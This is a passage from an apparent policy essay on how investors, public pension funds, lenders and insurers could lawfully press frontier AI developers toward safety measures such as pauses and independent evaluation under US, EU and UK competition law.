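A developer that agrees with its rivals to pause faces more legal risk than a shareholder that asks it to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models:

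- If each developer decides for itself, there is little antitrust risk because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might find it illegal per se.

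Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Investors were treated more leniently in the coal case because they don't mine coal. They could lose that advantage by acting as go-betweens. Suppose a pension fund tells Google that Anthropic will delay its next model if Google does the same, and then tells Anthropic that Google agrees. The fund would have arranged an agreement between the two developers without their having spoken to each other. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although Apple wasn't a publisher.

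A developer asked to give up sales will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. Universal owners, who hold shares in all of them, seem well placed to reassure it, but doing so creates legal danger. This seriously limits what they can do. They can safely make the same request to every developer in public, but they shouldn't pass on one developer's private answer to another or promise that a request applies only if everyone agrees.

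If a delay needs every developer to take part, owners would do better to lobby together for a law. Felstead notes that a developer that stops because a statute requires it isn't conspiring. He also thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes President Trump's opposition as one of the obstacles.

### Outside evaluators as a first demand

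Independent evaluation is probably the best first demand, because two developers have already accepted it. In his September essay, Amodei asked developers to let outside teams check their safety work from inside their offices. Anthropic's version includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

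Both companies followed through, but on different terms. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

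Owners could ask every other frontier developer to do at least this much, and to publish:

- who the evaluators are and what they can see;
- what the company may remove from their reports;
- how long it may delay publication, and whether it has done so.

A shareholder can check these things without understanding how a model works. The request doesn't require developers to agree with one another, since each can choose its own evaluators and negotiate its own terms. A developer that refuses would have to explain why it can't do what its competitors can.

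This could create two legal problems. An evaluator that works with several developers, as METR does, may learn when each plans to release its next model, so its contracts should forbid it from sharing those plans. If investors asked for evaluators to be able to veto releases, the arrangement would start to look like Felstead's shared auditor.

Evaluators with no veto can make it much harder for a reckless company to hide what it knows, though they can't stop the company. Their reports would give shareholders, insurers and governments information to act on.

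### Four ways to organise the owners

The climate coalitions made themselves vulnerable by having members. A politician could write to everyone on the list, and each departure was news. Owners could organise in at least four ways, and only a membership coalition needs a list of names:

| Design | Evidence of an agreement | If a large investor drops out | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership coalition | A public list and shared goals | The coalition loses assets and credibility | Easy to attack |
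| Published standard without members | Very little | Hardly anyone notices | Nobody has to do the work |
| One public fund that announces its votes | Very little, if others decide for themselves | The others can still follow the fund | Others may not follow |
| Conditions in managers' contracts | A contract with one's own agent | Only that owner's money is affected | Slow, and hard for small funds |

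A membership coalition can still last if it asks for little and doesn't depend on the Big Three. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has operated on those terms since 2022, and Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams describe it as an excellent example for other investors. Its members would be under much more pressure to leave if it made demands that cost developers more.

The banking alliance no longer has members, but its guidance remains as a published standard. For AI, an expert body could write a short voting policy, such as voting against the chair of any frontier developer that doesn't admit independent evaluators. Investors in funds with pass-through voting could then choose that policy if their fund manager offered it. The manager would cast the votes without joining any coalition.

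If clients wrote their wishes into their contracts, BlackRock would no longer have to worry about using their money for goals they hadn't chosen. A manager could also point to the contract when a hostile politician asked why it voted as it did.

A client can also pay for the work. If a pension fund with $10 billion under a manager agreed to raise the fee by 0.003 percentage points, it would pay an extra $300,000 a year, which is what Bebchuk and Hirst assumed one member of a stewardship team costs. The owner needs its own account or a voting choice to do this, because a manager can't run a shared index fund by one client's rules. Owners who agree to insist on the same clause have made an agreement among themselves, so they should limit the clause to demands near the top of the exposure ranking.

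The designs work better together. An independent body could write a standard, a public fund could announce that it will vote according to the standard, and other owners could put it in their contracts if they like it, all without having to promise each other anything.

### CalPERS and Norway's fund as leaders

Two public funds already do some of this. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, helped found Climate Action 100+, and a CalPERS executive was the first chair of its steering committee. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting and explains any vote against the board.

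The funds' size is an advantage under US securities rules. Norway's fund owns far more than most pension funds but usually less than 5% of a large American company. Below that threshold, it can bargain openly with its votes without risking its eligibility for Schedule 13G, the shorter disclosure form available to some owners of more than 5%.

Both funds opposed Exxon directors in May 2024, after the company sued two of its shareholders over a climate proposal. CalPERS announced it would vote against all 12 directors, while Norway's fund opposed only the lead independent director, Joseph Hooley. Their different votes are good evidence that they decided separately, but they had little influence, as all 12 directors won with between 87% and 98% of the vote. A public fund can lead lawfully and still have few followers, especially when the largest managers side with the board.

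Publicity isn't always the best way to press companies. For more than twenty years, CalPERS published a list of companies it considered badly run. It switched to private talks in 2010, after its consultants found that companies it had approached privately went on to do better than those it had named. This comparison is weak, because CalPERS may have named the companies that had already refused to listen.

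A public owner has a better financial reason to lead than an index manager of the same size. In the earlier invented example of longer testing, a fund with 1.5% of the market would have an expected gain of $1.05 billion. If the fund raised the chance of success by one percentage point by leading, the increase would be worth $10.5 million to the fund, while ten specialists would cost $3 million. An index manager would keep only a small fraction of that gain.

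The political risks are considerable, though. In August 2025 Norway's fund sold its stake in the machinery maker Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department objected, and Senator Lindsey Graham threatened Norway with tariffs. That November Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules on ethical exclusions, partly because the government feared that the fund would have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. The dispute was about selling shares rather than voting them, but it suggests that Norway would be cautious about a fight with the companies that make up so much of its savings.

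CalPERS is safer in some ways. It has no outside clients for Texas to take away. Federal antitrust law also leaves room for states to pursue their own policies, though a court would probably want to see a clear California policy behind a campaign that restricted competition. Norway's fund has less protection because US law lets plaintiffs sue foreign states over commercial activity.

But CalPERS would face pressure in California, where most of America's leading AI developers have their headquarters and the state budget relies heavily on taxes from people who have grown rich on technology shares. The fund's members include workers whose jobs AI may threaten, and its trustees include politicians. CalPERS could fairly easily defend a campaign limited to independent evaluation to all of these groups, but it would find a campaign to delay models harder to defend.

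### Lenders and insurers

Lenders can press a developer for safety even when one shareholder controls the vote. In October 2025, for example, Meta put a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana into a joint venture financed mostly by debt. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders, but he can't borrow that much without meeting lenders' terms.

Lenders could require developers to have strong security against model theft or to report serious incidents promptly. Banks that make a loan together have to agree on its terms, which is an ordinary and lawful part of lending. An agreement to refuse all loans to developers that release models too quickly would look much more like a boycott.

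The banking alliance's main weakness would be worse here. A bank that slowed AI development would risk the loans it had already made as well as its fees. Data centres repay their debts with rent from companies that need computing power, so lenders want demand to keep growing. If a bank insists on strict terms, a bond fund can make the loan instead.

Since 2003, banks that finance large projects have used a shared standard for managing social and environmental risks, the Equator Principles. But JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the association behind the principles in early 2024, around the time large asset managers were leaving Climate Action 100+. Lenders are therefore most useful for demands that also protect their loans, such as security, and are unlikely to help with a slowdown.

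Insurers have a better motive, since they lose money when something goes wrong. The mutual insurer of American nuclear plants bases its premiums partly on safety ratings from the industry's own inspection body, which gives each plant a financial reason to do well. A liability insurer could charge AI developers less if they let in independent evaluators.

US insurers also have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law where states regulate them, so they can share data on losses. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so they couldn't jointly refuse to insure a developer.

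But insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought permission from regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a harm has no reason to prevent it. A catastrophe would also cost far more than any policy would pay, so premiums would reflect only a small part of the danger.

### Whether UK and EU guidance would cover AI safety

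Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union have told companies how they can cooperate on sustainability, which American authorities have not. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include what lawyers call a soft safe harbour. Competitors can adopt a shared sustainability standard with little risk if it meets six conditions:

- Every interested competitor can take part in choosing the standard.
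- Nobody has to adopt it.
- Companies can go further than it requires.
- They exchange no more sensitive information than they need to.
- Outsiders can adopt the standard later on fair terms.
- The standard doesn't significantly raise prices or lower quality, or else the participants have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a developer could argue that protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks qualifies. A common standard for independent evaluation could probably meet all six conditions. A delay or a cap would fail the last condition, because the leading developers surely have more than 20% of the market and their customers would get a worse product.

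An agreement outside the safe harbour can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm to the product's buyers. The Commission counts benefits to society only where the people who benefit largely overlap with those buyers. That overlap would help AI developers make their case, since a pandemic or a failed power grid would hurt most of their customers too. But the companies would have to show how large the benefit is, and nobody can measure the danger with much confidence.

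Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. They can still ask the Commission for informal guidance, which it gave in 2025 to a port operator that wanted to buy electric equipment jointly with its competitors. The Commission might be less receptive to an agreement to slow AI development, because the EU's competition chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

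European investors may not need the safe harbour for the milder demands. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei proposed has been EU law since August 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the rules faced a first enforcement test in October 2026 over incidents at AI developers. Investors who ask a developer to obey those rules are asking it to do what the law already requires.

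The 2023 guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is more permissive about climate change but narrower overall, because it covers only environmental agreements. For climate agreements, companies can count benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the product. The CMA also promised not to fine companies that had discussed their plans with it beforehand and dealt with any concerns it raised. It later reviewed a plan by the conservation group WWF for competing supermarkets to ask their suppliers to set climate targets, and raised no serious objection. That plan closely resembles a group of owners asking many AI developers for the same precaution.

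AI safety doesn't fit the British guidance as written, because it isn't an environmental goal. But the reason for treating climate agreements generously applies quite well to AI safety, since an AI catastrophe would also harm many people who never bought the product. The CMA could publish similar guidance for AI safety without new legislation. Until it does, a joint demand on AI safety in Britain falls under ordinary competition law, as it does in the United States.
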